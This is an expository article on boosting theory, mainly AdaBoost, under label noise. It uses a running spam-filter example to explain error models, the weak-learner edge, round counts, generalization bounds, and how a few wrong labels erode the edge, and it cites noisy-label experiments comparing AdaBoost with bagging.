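# Learning from unreliable supervisors: how boosting guarantees degrade when labelers err occasionally

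## Weak learners, labelers and the kinds of error a labeler makes

Boosting is a family of machine-learning methods that combine many inaccurate prediction rules into one accurate rule. Like other supervised learning, it needs a supervisor, a person or system that supplies the training signal. A supervisor that attaches an answer, called a label, to each training example is a labeler. The classical theory of boosting assumes that every label is correct. Real labelers make mistakes, and how much of the theory still holds depends on how many mistakes they make and on which examples.

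Suppose someone trains a spam filter on a thousand emails, and the recipient who labeled 500 of them "spam" and 500 "good" got ten wrong. Each email with its label is an example. Every example starts with weight 1/1000, and the weights always add up to one. *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) gives a typical crude rule for this task, which is to predict spam if the phrase "buy now" occurs in the email. Suppose the rule flags 130 of the emails labeled spam and 30 of those labeled good. It then disagrees with the label on 370 + 30 = 400 examples. Its weighted error, the total weight of those examples, is 0.4. Its edge, written γ, is its weighted accuracy minus one half, here 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, compared with zero for a coin toss.

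A weak learner is an algorithm that takes weighted examples and returns a rule like this one, which does slightly better than chance on that weighting. Each round of boosting calls the weak learner once and then changes the weights. In AdaBoost, the version that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1995, the new rule counts in the final vote by an amount α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the rule's error. For the "buy now" rule, α is about 0.2. AdaBoost then multiplies the weight of every misclassified example by e^α and the weight of every other example by e^(−α), and rescales the weights to add up to one.

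In the example, the weight of each of the 400 misclassified emails rises from 1/1000 to 1/800, and the weight of each of the other 600 falls to 1/1200, so each group now holds half the total weight. The "buy now" rule has zero edge under the new weights, so the weak learner has to find another pattern, perhaps in the sender's address. After many rounds, the filter classifies a new email by a weighted vote of all the rules. If every rule had an edge in its own round, the share of training labels that the vote gets wrong shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

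### The boosting question

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked in the late 1980s whether a weak learner, an algorithm that does slightly better than guessing, can always be turned into an algorithm that is as accurate as desired. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that it can. His construction calls the weak learner three times to get three rules. The first is trained on the original examples, the second on a reweighted version where the first rule is right exactly half the time, and the third only on examples where the first two disagree. The final prediction is the majority vote of the three rules. If each rule has error a on its own weighting, the vote has error at most 3a² − 2a³, so an error of 0.4 falls to at most 0.352. Applying the construction recursively reduces the error to any level above zero.

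The proof depends on the definition of a weak learner, which requires an edge on every weighting of the examples, including weightings that look nothing like the collected data. *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting* (Kearns, 1988), a project for a machine-learning class, had already shown that an edge on one weighting is not enough. Its example starts from a classification problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible, telling squares from non-squares modulo the product of two large primes, and adds two special points with obvious labels. Each special point carries one percent of the weight of its class. A learner that memorizes the two points and guesses at random on everything else is right 50.5% of the time. This edge of 0.005 is real, but raising accuracy even to 51% would require beating chance on the hard numbers. The definition rules this learner out, because its edge vanishes on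 a weighting that leaves out the two points.

Kearns also showed that running the weak learner many times on unchanged data and taking a majority vote can fail. His counterexample has four kinds of positive example, with probabilities 0.51, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.01, and a weak learner that stops as soon as its rule covers noticeably more than half of the positive examples. Nearly every run stops before it has learned anything about the rarest kind, so the majority vote gets that kind wrong no matter how many runs are added. Changing the weights of the examples between rounds prevents this.

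Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) describe the same danger from the booster's side in *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise*. A weak learner might classify the same small set of examples correctly in every round and guess on the rest. It would meet its guarantee as long as that set carried enough weight, but it would add nothing new after the first round. The booster therefore has to shrink the set's weight until the weak learner can meet its guarantee only by classifying other examples correctly.

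Requiring an edge on every weighting is a strong but coherent demand when all the labels are right, because there is a true pattern to find under any weighting. But in the example of the thousand emails with ten wrong labels, some weightings put most of the weight on the ten mislabeled emails. On those weightings, a weak learner could have an edge only by predicting the recipient's mistakes.

### A failed round and a wrong label

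The word "error" covers two different problems in a boosting round. The weak learner may return a rule with no edge on the current weights, or the labeler may have mislabeled some of the examples.

The theory has always allowed for weak learners that sometimes return bad rules. Schapire's 1990 definition only requires a weak learner to succeed with high probability, and his proof handles failures by defining a "good run" as one in which every call delivers its promised edge and every estimate of a rule's error is accurate enough. Helmbold and Warmuth (1992), in *On Weak Learning*, use a looser definition, under which the weak learner needs only a small probability of finding a rule with error slightly below one half. They warn that giving a weak learner more data may not help, because the definition allows its edge to shrink toward zero as the sample grows. The boosting constructions instead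 call it repeatedly on small, differently filtered samples.

A failed round does not change the data. If the labels are right, the booster can measure the new rule's weighted error before using it, discard the rule if the error is too high, and call the weak learner again on a fresh sample. A wrong label stays in the data through every round and also distorts this measurement, because a rule that correctly classifies a mislabeled email as spam is counted as wrong. On the thousand emails, ten of which are mislabeled, a perfect filter would have a measured error of 1%, and a filter with no measured error would be wrong about ten emails. If enough weight gathers on the wrong labels, they can also cause a round to fail, and calling the weak learner again then does not help.

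The sizes of the two errors also aren't comparable. Boosting routinely uses weak rules that err on 40% of the weight. The label error rate, η, is the share of the original, unweighted examples that have wrong labels. Here η is 0.01, which already breaks the assumption behind the proof.

### Four models of label error

The rate η gives the fraction of labels that are wrong, but not which examples are mislabeled. Learning theorists use a few standard error models to describe this, which differ in how much they restrict the pattern of errors. These models are assumptions that may or may not be justified in practice, and the same labeler can fit one model on some examples and another elsewhere.

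The mildest kind of labeler error is random classification noise, in which each label flips independently with the same probability η. This probability must be below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced this kind of noise with the example of a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers from the results of luggage searches. Occasionally a search misses a smuggler's contraband, or someone has hidden contraband in an innocent traveler's bag, and the chance of such an error is the same for every traveler. A storage fault that occasionally flips the bit holding an email's label, but never changes the email itself, would be a similar case in a machine.

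Few labelers err at the same rate on every example. Kolcz and Cormack found that labeling errors in email data can depend substantially on the content of the message, and remarked that uniform noise seldom occurs in practice. The Massart noise model allows the probability of a flip, η(x), to vary with the example x in any way, even a hostile one, provided that it never exceeds a bound η below one half. The learner does not know η(x). Diakonikolas and colleagues give the example of handwriting, where a reader is much more likely to mistake a cursive "e" for an "a" than to misread a printed capital. Similarly, a scanner with random sensor noise might garble faint print more often than bold print. Random classification noise is the special case in which η(x) is the same for every example.

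The Massart bound guarantees that the right label is more likely than the wrong one on every example. A labeler with a fixed misconception violates this bound. For example, if a recipient forgets that she subscribed to a shop's newsletters and reports all of them as spam, the flip probability on those newsletters is one, and asking her to label them again will not correct the errors.

Agnostic noise covers such cases by allowing an arbitrary share of the labels to be wrong, in any pattern, while the examples themselves still come from the true distribution. In the version used in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026), an adversary replaces the true labeling function with another that differs from it on at most a share η of the examples. The name comes from *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, 1994), which uses "agnostic" in its literal sense of "not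 known" because the designer no longer assumes that a simple rule generated the labels. The learner then tries to come close to the best rule in some reference class, however good or bad that rule is. This suits spam fairly well, since whether a shop's newsletter is spam may have no answer beyond what different recipients say.

A natural example of a machine labeler is an existing program that labels data for a new one. In *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, Cormack and Mojdeh trained personal spam filters only on the labels from a commercial desktop filter, which wrongly blocked 0.63% of good messages and let through 6.64% of spam. At the same rate of wrongly blocked mail, a naive Bayes filter, which scores messages by how often their words and fragments occur in each class, let through only 0.29% of spam. A logistic regression filter trained on the same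 labels let through 5.98%, because it had largely learned the desktop filter's mistakes. Whether a learner averages out a labeler's errors as noise or copies them therefore depends on the learner as well as the labeler, and none of the four models captures this.

Under malicious noise, each example the learner requests has probability η of coming from an adversary, who chooses the input as well as the label. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li allow the adversary to know the true rule, the data distribution and the learning algorithm's current internal state. Spam filters learn partly from data that their users generate, as *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out. A spammer can therefore open an account, write messages meant to mislead the filter and mark them as good. With such malicious users in mind, Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor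 designed a reputation system for people who report spam.

Malicious noise need not be deliberate. Kearns and Li mention communication equipment that malfunctions repeatedly for a short time and corrupts a burst of examples. They assumed the worst case because hardware faults may be rare but still corrupt data unpredictably, which makes any milder assumption about the form of the errors hard to defend. A harsher model, called nasty noise, lets the adversary see the whole clean sample before choosing which examples to replace, whereas under malicious noise that choice is left to chance.

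Actual feedback mixes different kinds of error. Sculley and Cormack describe the labels that real email users supply as often mistaken, inconsistent or even maliciously inaccurate, so a single pool of users would make several of these kinds of error. When deciding what to assume about labelers, it is safer to ask which examples they get wrong before asking how many.

### Which distribution an error rate refers to

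A labeler's average error rate depends on the mix of cases being labeled. Cormack and Mojdeh report that users typically mislabel 5% or more of the messages they label. They note that email programs usually ask for feedback only on messages that the filter got wrong or that were hard to classify. The 5% therefore describes a selected and probably difficult set of messages, and the rate over a whole inbox could be much lower.

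A labeler's error rate can differ widely between easy and hard cases. Suppose 900 of the thousand emails are easy and 100 are hard, and that two of the ten wrong labels are on easy emails and eight on hard ones. The labeler's error rate is then 1% overall, about 0.2% on the easy emails and 8% on the hard ones. An auditor who checks a random sample will find the 1% rate, while a training procedure that concentrates on hard cases will face a rate closer to 8%.

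Boosting is such a procedure, and it shifts the rate of wrong labels even when the errors are unrelated to difficulty. If the ten wrong labels are scattered at random and the first rule is correct about the true status of 90% of the emails, it will disagree with the label on about 99 of the 990 correctly labeled emails. It will also disagree on about nine of the ten mislabeled ones, because it is right about them. After one AdaBoost update, these 108 emails share half of the total weight. The mislabeled emails' share of the weight rises from 1% to about 4.2%, although no label has changed.

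Angluin and Laird also caution that if a noisy line corrupts whole examples, not just their labels, the learner sees a distribution different from the true one, and any accuracy it achieves is on the distribution it saw. In email, the effects of selection and difficulty tend to coincide. Kolcz and Cormack found that methods for detecting label errors from a classifier's confidence tend to pick out the messages that human assessors are likely to mislabel. A labeler's 1% error rate on the natural mix of mail is therefore weak evidence about the labels that boosting will weight most heavily ten rounds later.

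## How large an edge boosting needs, and what a failed round costs

How far boosting shifts the weights, and for how many rounds, depends on the weak learner's edge. When every label is correct, any fixed edge above zero is enough, but the number of rounds needed to reach a given error grows with the inverse square of the edge, and the amount of data needed can grow as fast.

### AdaBoost and its error bound

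Each of the m emails has a label y_i, which is +1 for spam or −1 for good. Each rule h_t also returns +1 or −1, so the product y_i h_t(x_i) is +1 when the rule agrees with the label and −1 when it does not. As before, the rule of round t, with weighted error ε_t and edge γ_t = ½ − ε_t, gets a vote of α_t = ½ ln((1 − ε_t)/ε_t). Every email starts with weight 1/m. In each round, AdaBoost multiplies email i's weight by exp(−α_t y_i h_t(x_i)), then divides all the weights by their new sum, Z_t. The final classifier predicts the sign of F(x) = Σ α_t h_t(x), summed over all T rounds.

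The error bound comes from the sums Z_t. In round t, the correctly classified examples hold weight 1 − ε_t and shrink by the factor e^(−α_t), while the misclassified ones hold weight ε_t and grow by e^(α_t). Therefore

Z_t = (1 − ε_t) e^(−α_t) + ε_t e^(α_t).

AdaBoost sets α_t to minimize this sum. The minimum is 2√(ε_t(1 − ε_t)), which equals √(1 − 4γ_t²). The "buy now" rule has an edge of 0.1, so its Z_t is √0.96, or about 0.980.

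After T rounds, the weight of example i is exp(−y_i F(x_i)) divided by m times the product of all the Z_t. Because the weights add up to one, the average of exp(−y_i F(x_i)) over the m examples must equal that product. If the final vote gets example i wrong, then y_i F(x_i) is zero or negative and the exponential is at least 1. The share of examples that the vote gets wrong therefore cannot exceed the average:

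training error ≤ Π √(1 − 4γ_t²) ≤ exp(−2 Σ γ_t²).

The second step uses the inequality 1 − x ≤ e^(−x). If all the edges equal γ, the right-hand side becomes exp(−2γ²T). Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound on the chance that a majority of T independent voters is wrong when each is right with probability ½ + γ. The reweighting gives AdaBoost's combined vote this same bound on its training error, even though its rules are not independent.

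### Rounds against edge

With m examples, the smallest nonzero training error is 1/m, so the vote makes no training mistakes once the bound falls below 1/m. This happens when T exceeds ln(m)/(2γ²), which gives the following numbers of rounds.

| Edge in every round | Factor per round | Rounds for 1,000 examples | Rounds for 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.917 | 87 | 173 |
| 0.1 | 0.980 | 346 | 691 |
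| 0.05 | 0.995 | 1,382 | 2,764 |
| 0.01 | 0.9998 | 34,539 | 69,078 |

A thousand times as much data only doubles the number of rounds. *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* (2026) describes this logarithmic growth as a crucial property of boosting. The edge, γ, matters much more, since halving it quadruples the rounds. *Of Dice and Games* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2024) notes that a number of calls proportional to 1/γ² is necessary as well as sufficient, so a cleverer algorithm cannot avoid this.

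These guarantees are for the worst case, and they are loose in the early rounds. The "buy now" rule alone has a training error of 0.4, but at an edge of 0.1 the bound does not fall below 0.4 until round 45.

AdaBoost does not need to know the edge in advance, because it measures each rule's error and weights that rule's vote accordingly. The edges can differ from round to round. With 1,000 examples, training error is guaranteed to be zero once the squared edges add up to more than 3.45, and one round with edge 0.2 adds as much to this sum as four rounds with edge 0.1.

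The edges have to stay above some fixed level. If the edge in round t is 0.1/t, every edge is positive, but the squares add up to only 0.016 over infinitely many rounds, and the bound never falls below 0.96. The definition of a weak learner therefore requires the same minimum edge on every weighting.

*Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners* (da Cunha, Larsen and Zou, 2026) points to an equivalent form of that demand, which comes from von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games. If for every weighting of the emails some available rule has an edge of at least 0.1, then some weighted vote of those rules puts at least 60% of its voting power behind the right label on every email. Conversely, if such a vote exists, then under any weighting the rules in it are right on at least 60% of the weight on average, so at least one of them has an edge of 0.1 or more. The edge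 that boosting needs therefore depends on the rules and the labeled data together, and changing the algorithm cannot create it.

### Rounds that fail

A rule with a weighted error of exactly one half gets a vote of ½ ln 1 = 0, so the round leaves the weights and the bound unchanged and wastes one call to the weak learner. A deterministic weak learner would return the same rule every time it was given the same weights, so a second attempt needs fresh randomness, such as a new sample drawn according to the weights.

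Occasional failures of this kind add few calls to the weak learner. The definition of a weak learner in Larsen and Ritzert's *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning* allows it to fail with any constant probability below one. When the labels are right, the booster can detect a failed call and repeat it, so a weak learner that fails half the time needs about two calls per successful round. At edge 0.1, boosting 1,000 examples then takes about 692 calls on average, compared with 346 if no call fails.

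A rule that is worse than chance does no harm either, because boosting gives it a negative vote, which reverses its predictions. If its weighted error is 0.6, then α_t is about −0.2, and the reversed rule has an error of 0.4, making it as useful as the "buy now" rule. A rule with an error of 0.9 is even more useful, since its reversal has an edge of 0.4. It multiplies the bound by 0.6, about the same reduction as 25 rounds at edge 0.1.

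All of this depends on measuring the error correctly. Suppose a rule's true weighted error is 0.6 but the booster measures 0.4, perhaps because it estimated the error from a small sample. The booster then gives the rule a positive vote, and the bound rises by a factor of 1.061, which undoes about three rounds at edge 0.1. Mistakes about rules that seem very accurate raise the bound far more, because AdaBoost gives those rules large votes. If a rule seems to err on 1% of the weight but actually errs on half, its vote is about 2.3, and the bound rises by a factor of five, which takes 79 rounds at edge 0.1 to undo.

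### Votes fixed in advance

Some boosting methods count all rules equally, without first measuring how well each one performs. The algorithm in *Of Dice and Games* does this and changes the example weights by a fixed step. *A Theory of Multiclass Boosting* (Mukherjee and Schapire, 2011) also analyzes strategies in which every rule has one vote. A failed round does more harm in these methods because they do not reduce or reverse a bad rule's vote.

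If a booster is designed for an edge of 0.1 in every round and therefore fixes all votes at α = ½ ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.203, the formula for Z_t still gives the factor by which each round changes the bound. A good round, with error 0.4, multiplies the bound by 0.980 as before. A round with error 0.9 now multiplies it by 1.184, which cancels about eight good rounds. Even a coin-toss rule, with error 0.5, multiplies it by 1.021, which cancels exactly one good round.

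If the failed rounds all have an error of 0.9, the bound stops falling when they make up about 11% of the total. The guarantee is then lost even though the rules are still better than chance on average, with an average edge of 0.89 × 0.1 − 0.11 × 0.4, or about 0.046 before rounding the shares.

Smaller votes restore it. For a fixed vote α, the factor in each round satisfies

Z_t ≤ exp(α²/2 − 2αγ_t).

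Each round adds α²/2 to the exponent, whatever rule the weak learner returns, and subtracts 2α times that rule's edge. After T rounds with average edge γ̄, the bound is at most exp(−T(2αγ̄ − α²/2)). This falls as T grows whenever 0 < α < 4γ̄, so any positive average edge is enough if the vote α is small enough. The best choice is α = 2γ̄, which gives exp(−2γ̄²T), the original guarantee with the average edge in place of the minimum.

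The following table compares the three ways of setting votes. For each, it gives the factor for each kind of round and the share of rounds that must have error 0.9 for the bound to stop falling, if all the other rounds have edge 0.1.

| Vote | Error 0.4 | Error 0.5 | Error 0.9 | Share at which progress stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured each round | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.600 | never |
| Fixed at 0.203 | 0.980 | 1.021 | 1.184 | 10.8% |
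| Fixed at 0.1 | 0.985 | 1.005 | 1.085 | 15.6% |

If 11 of every 100 rounds fail, the bound on training error rises slowly with a vote of 0.203. With a vote of 0.1, it falls by about 0.45% per round and guarantees zero training error on 1,000 examples after about 1,540 rounds, more than four times the 346 that suffice without failures. As the vote shrinks further, the share of failed rounds that boosting can tolerate approaches 20%, where the average edge reaches zero and no positive vote helps.

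The proof in *Of Dice and Games* has the same structure. It shows that, on every training example, the rules' average loss over all rounds is at most slightly higher than the weak learner's average weighted loss. A few bad rounds therefore do no harm if the other rounds make up for them. The booster needs a rough estimate of the edge to choose its step size. If none is available, Bressan and colleagues suggest starting with a high guess and halving it after each failure, which multiplies the running time by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of 1/γ.

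### What counts as chance with more than two labels

With two labels, when both kinds of error count equally, a rule beats chance if its weighted accuracy exceeds one half. With k labels, a random guess is right with probability 1/k, but Mukherjee and Schapire show that requiring the weak learner only to exceed 1/k is too weak a condition for boosting.

Their counterexample has three possible labels and two training examples, a with label 1 and b with label 2. The weak learner has two rules, one that always answers 1 and one that always answers 2. However the examples are weighted, one of these rules is right on at least half the total weight, well above the one third that random guessing achieves. But each rule gives a and b the same label, so no combination of the rules can classify both correctly.

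Requiring more than 50% accuracy regardless of the number of labels makes boosting possible, but this requirement is too strict. Simple rules such as decision stumps, which compare one feature with one threshold, often cannot reach 50% when there are many labels, although combinations of them can be very accurate.

Mukherjee and Schapire found the exact condition, which lies between the two. The booster assigns a penalty to every possible answer on every example, so in reading handwritten digits it can penalize confusing a 7 with a 9 more than confusing a 7 with a 0. The condition compares the weak learner with random guessers that are more likely, by a small fixed advantage, to give the right label than any particular wrong one. The weak learner meets the condition if, for every set of penalties in which the right answer has the lowest, it finds a rule that incurs no more penalty than the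 worst of these guessers. Boosting to perfect training accuracy is possible exactly when the available rules satisfy this condition for some fixed advantage.

In the counterexample, the booster can set the cost at −1 for a right answer, +1 for confusing labels 1 and 2, and 0 for predicting label 3. Each constant rule then gives one right answer and makes one confusion, so its total cost is zero. Every guesser with a slight preference for the right label has a negative expected cost, so the two rules fail the test, as they should.

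*Iterative Weak Learnability and Multi-Class AdaBoost* (Cho and Libgober, 2021) gives a condition that is simpler to check: the weak learner must beat chance on every subset of at least two labels. This also excludes the counterexample, because on labels 1 and 2 with equal weights, each constant rule is right exactly half the time, which is no better than chance.

Boosting may still help a weak learner that misses these conditions, but in the worst case it can reduce a guaranteed error only to the next threshold below it. For ordinary error with k labels, the thresholds are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to (k − 1)/k. For example, a digit reader with ten labels might be right 30% of the time on every weighting, three times as often as a random guess. Its error of 0.7 lies between 2/3 and 3/4, so the theory guarantees an improvement only to 2/3, the error of a random guess among three remaining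 candidates. *Of Dice and Games* extends this result from ordinary error to arbitrary costs.

### What counts as chance when errors have different costs

The threshold of one half also changes when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose that blocking a good email costs 1 and letting a spam message through costs 0.25. A filter that ignores the message and flags it with probability 0.2 has an expected cost of 0.2 on a good email, and of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 on spam. It therefore has an average cost of 0.2 on any mix of mail, and no other coin does better against the worst mix. In general, if the two costs are w₊ and w₋, a coin can guarantee an average cost of

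V = w₊w₋ / (w₊ + w₋).

Bressan and colleagues prove in *Of Dice and Games* that if a weak learner guarantees an average cost below this value, V, on every weighting, boosting can bring the cost as close to zero as desired. A guarantee of V or more is useless, because random guessing can meet it too.

The final vote changes as well. In the example, boosting continues until the average cost of the rules on every training email is below 0.2. At that point, fewer than a fifth of the rules flag any good email. Fewer than four fifths let any spam message through, so more than a fifth flag it. The combined filter therefore blocks a message when more than a fifth of the rules flag it, whereas a simple majority vote could let spam through.

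One can also track the two kinds of mistake separately, without choosing costs. Let FP be the share of the total weight that falls on good emails the rule flags, and FN the share that falls on spam it lets through. A guarantee on both is strong enough for boosting exactly when √FP + √FN < 1. The total error alone does not determine this. A weak learner that guarantees FP ≤ 0.01 and FN ≤ 0.8 satisfies the condition, although its total error may reach 0.81. A guarantee of 0.25 on each keeps the total error to at most one half but is too weak, because a learner that ignores the emails' content can meet it by estimating what share of the weight is spam and flagging each email at random with that probability.

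The weak learner must also meet the same kind of guarantee in every round. *Generalized Adaptive Boosting and the Geometry of Mistakes* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) considers a weak learner that, on each weighting of the emails, either flags no good email and misses spam worth at most half the total weight, or misses no spam and flags good emails worth at most half the total weight. Either guarantee would be enough for boosting if it held every time, but a learner that can switch between them may be useless, because it can qualify by always predicting whichever class currently holds more weight.

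When boosting is possible, the algorithm works without knowing which pairs of error rates the weak learner can achieve. It guesses the relative weight of the two kinds of mistake and tries to boost. If the attempt fails, it uses the failure to decide whether the guess was too high or too low. This search multiplies the number of calls to the weak learner by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ now measures the distance from the error rates achievable by flipping coins.

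Unreliable calls are a harder problem in this setting than in ordinary boosting. If the booster is not given the weak learner's guarantee, it cannot determine from a rule's two error rates whether the call succeeded. The 2026 method therefore assumes that calls succeed with probability above two thirds. It makes several calls in each round and finds a central point, a two-dimensional version of the median, among the resulting pairs of error rates. It then chooses among the rules at random, in proportions that achieve this central pair. It is an open question whether the two-thirds limit can be lowered.

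### Why low training error carries over to new data

A filter that classifies all its training emails correctly could have memorized them. The usual argument against this compares the number of labelings the filter could have fitted with the number possible. The VC dimension d of a set of rules is the size of the largest collection of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. On m examples, the set can produce at most about m^d different labelings, and a vote of T rules from it can produce roughly m^(dT). AdaBoost needs only about ln(m)/γ² rounds, so for large m its vote can produce only a tiny fraction of the 2^m possible labelings. The vote is therefore very unlikely to fit all the training labels by luck and still do badly on new emails.

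Counting rounds in this way suggests that extra rounds should make the filter worse, but in practice AdaBoost's error on new data often keeps falling, or at least does not rise, over hundreds of rounds. The margin helps explain this. It is the share of the voting power behind the right label minus the share behind the wrong one. Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, uses the fact that after ln(m)/γ² rounds, twice the number that guarantees zero training error, every training example has a margin above γ/2. For 1,000 emails and an edge of 0.1, this takes 691 rounds, and by then at least 52.5% of the voting power is right on each email. With an idea for the proof that arose in exchanges with ChatGPT 5.5, Høgsgaard showed that AdaBoost's error on new data is then at most proportional to

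d ln(mγ²/d)/(mγ²) + ln(1/δ)/m,

where δ is the probability of drawing an unrepresentative training set. An earlier lower bound matches this over a wide range of values, so it describes AdaBoost's worst case up to a constant factor.

The logarithm in the first term is specific to AdaBoost. Larsen and Ritzert had already removed it with a different algorithm, which reaches a target error κ with a number of examples proportional to

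d/(κγ²) + ln(1/δ)/κ.

Their method draws many overlapping subsamples of the training data, runs a variant of AdaBoost on each until the margins are large, and combines the resulting classifiers by majority vote. Each classifier only has to reach an error of 1/200 on new data, and the majority vote reduces the error from there. They also proved that for some problems no algorithm can reduce the number of examples by more than a constant factor, even if it knows the data distribution and every pattern that might be the true one. Halving the target error therefore doubles the amount of data needed, and halving the edge quadruples it.

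This result is the same for all sets of rules with the same VC dimension. Da Cunha, Larsen and Zou showed in October 2026 that simple rules often need much less data. Their refined measure, the γ-VC dimension, is the size of the largest collection of examples on which the rules offer a given edge for every labeling and every weighting. The number of examples needed is proportional to the sum of this dimension and ln(1/δ), divided by κ. An efficient algorithm matches this number, up to a constant factor in the edge, by repeatedly sampling the training set with replacement, running AdaBoost on each sample, and taking a majority vote.

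The γ-VC dimension is at most a constant times d/γ², which agrees with the earlier bound, but it can be much smaller. For decision stumps on data with p features, where p is at most about 1/γ², it grows roughly as √p/γ. Halving the edge then about doubles the data needed, whereas the general bound would quadruple it. For rules that test whether an example lies inside a box in a fixed number of dimensions, the γ-VC dimension also grows at a rate close to 1/γ.

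The γ-VC dimension also limits what the rules can fit. Any set of examples larger than this dimension has at least one labeling for which the weak learner lacks the required edge on some weighting. The weak-learning assumption excludes such labelings when all the labels are correct, but a labeler's mistakes can produce one.

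## How a few wrong labels remove the edge

A single wrong label can prevent any algorithm from meeting the definition of a weak learner. Suppose two of the thousand emails are copies of the same newsletter, and the recipient marked one as spam and the other as good. Any rule gives both copies the same answer, so on a weighting that puts half the weight on each copy, every rule has an error of exactly one half. A weak learner must have an edge on every weighting, so no algorithm can be a weak learner for these emails.

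Such a weighting matters because boosting can come near it. AdaBoost raises a mislabeled email's weight whenever a rule classifies that email correctly.

### How the weight on wrong labels grows

After choosing a rule with edge γ, AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each example the rule misclassifies by 1/(1 − 2γ) and the weight of every other example by 1/(1 + 2γ). For an edge of 0.1, these factors are 1.25 and about 0.83.

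Suppose that ten of 1,000 emails have wrong labels, and that every round's rule has an edge of 0.1 and predicts the true status of those ten. AdaBoost counts all ten predictions as mistakes, so after t rounds the ten emails have 0.01 × 1.25^t of the total weight. The table gives this share and the edge of a perfect filter, which classifies every email correctly.

| Rounds completed | Weight on the ten wrong labels | Edge of a perfect filter |
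|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.490 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.469 |
| 10 | 9.3% | 0.407 |
| 15 | 28.4% | 0.216 |
| 16 | 35.5% | 0.145 |
| 17 | 44.4% | 0.056 |
| 18 | 55.5% | −0.055 |

For the first ten rounds, almost nothing seems wrong. After 17 rounds, any rule that predicts the truth on all ten mislabeled emails errs on at least 44% of the weight, however well it does on the other 990, so it cannot have an edge of 0.1. After 18 rounds, even the perfect filter does worse than chance. If the weak learner returned it then, AdaBoost would give it a vote of about −0.11 and count its predictions in reverse.

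From here on, any rule with the required edge must repeat some of the recipient's mistakes. After 18 rounds, a rule that is right about all 990 correctly labeled emails must also agree with at least three of the ten wrong labels to reach an edge of 0.1, and a rule that gets some of those 990 wrong must agree with more. If the weak learner finds no rule with this edge, boosting stops far short of the 346 rounds that the guarantee requires for 1,000 examples.

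When the weak learner fits the wrong labels, the bound on training error still holds, but that error is measured against the labels, including the wrong ones. Fitting all ten mistakes lowers true accuracy on the training emails by only 1%. Accuracy on new emails can fall by more or less than that, depending on how many similar messages the rules that fit the mistakes also misclassify.

The mislabeled emails' share of the weight grows as fast as it can at this edge if every rule predicts the truth on all ten, as assumed here. Real weak rules make mistakes, and some of those mistakes will match a wrong label. If each rule is right about only 60% of the weight on the mislabeled emails, their share grows by a factor of 1.083 per round instead of 1.25. It then takes 47 rounds instead of 17 to pass 40%, the point at which a perfect filter's edge drops below 0.1, but 47 rounds is still early in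 a run of 346.

### What a cleaner labeler buys

If the label error rate is η and the rules keep predicting the truth on the mislabeled examples, the edge of a perfect rule after t rounds is

½ − η/(1 − 2γ)^t.

A perfect filter's edge falls below γ once the number of rounds t exceeds ln((½ − γ)/η) / ln(1/(1 − 2γ)). The error rate η appears only inside a logarithm, so reducing it by a given factor delays the drop by a fixed number of rounds. With one wrong label among the 1,000 emails instead of ten, the edge drops below 0.1 after 27 rounds, which is only ten rounds later. With one wrong label in a million examples, it drops below 0.1 after 58 rounds, while the guarantee for a million examples needs 691.

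| Edge in every round | Rounds until the truth falls below that edge, 1% wrong | The same, 0.1% wrong | Rounds the guarantee needs for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 | 12 | 87 |
| 0.1 | 17 | 27 | 346 |
| 0.05 | 37 | 58 | 1,382 |
| 0.01 | 193 | 307 | 34,539 |

A weaker learner delays the problem but does not prevent it. When the edge γ is small, the number of rounds until the true labeling loses its edge grows roughly as 1/γ, while the number the guarantee needs grows as 1/γ². With 1% wrong labels, the true labeling loses its edge after 8% of the required rounds when γ is 0.2, and after 0.6% of them when γ is 0.01.

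### AdaBoost with added label noise

Experimenters noticed in the 1990s that AdaBoost had trouble with wrong labels, before anyone had proved a theorem about it. The best-known study, *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (Dietterich, 2000), compares AdaBoost with two other ways of combining many trees, the more important of which is bagging. Its weak learner was C4.5, a standard algorithm for growing decision trees, which classify an example by a sequence of tests on its features. Bagging trains each tree on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set and gives every tree an equal vote. It never reweights examples according to earlier mistakes, and any given wrong label is missing from 36.8% of the trees on average.

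On 33 data sets with their original labels, AdaBoost was significantly more accurate than bagging on eight and significantly less accurate on one. Dietterich then mislabeled a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples in nine data sets on which at least two of the methods had differed. The table shows the number of data sets on which AdaBoost was significantly better, significantly worse, or neither.

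| Labels made wrong | AdaBoost against bagging (better / worse / tied) | AdaBoost against a single tree (better / worse / tied) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 / 0 / 4 | 6 / 0 / 3 |
| 5% | 1 / 5 / 3 | 3 / 3 / 3 |
| 10% | 1 / 6 / 2 | 2 / 3 / 4 |
| 20% | 0 / 6 / 3 | 3 / 6 / 0 |

With 5% of the labels wrong, the ranking reversed. At 20%, boosting did worse than a single tree on six of the nine data sets, while bagging did better than a single tree on seven and worse on none. Dietterich warns that his significance test gives somewhat too many false positives, but the reversal is too large and consistent for that to explain it. The test examples also had wrong labels, which raises every method's measured error without favoring any method.

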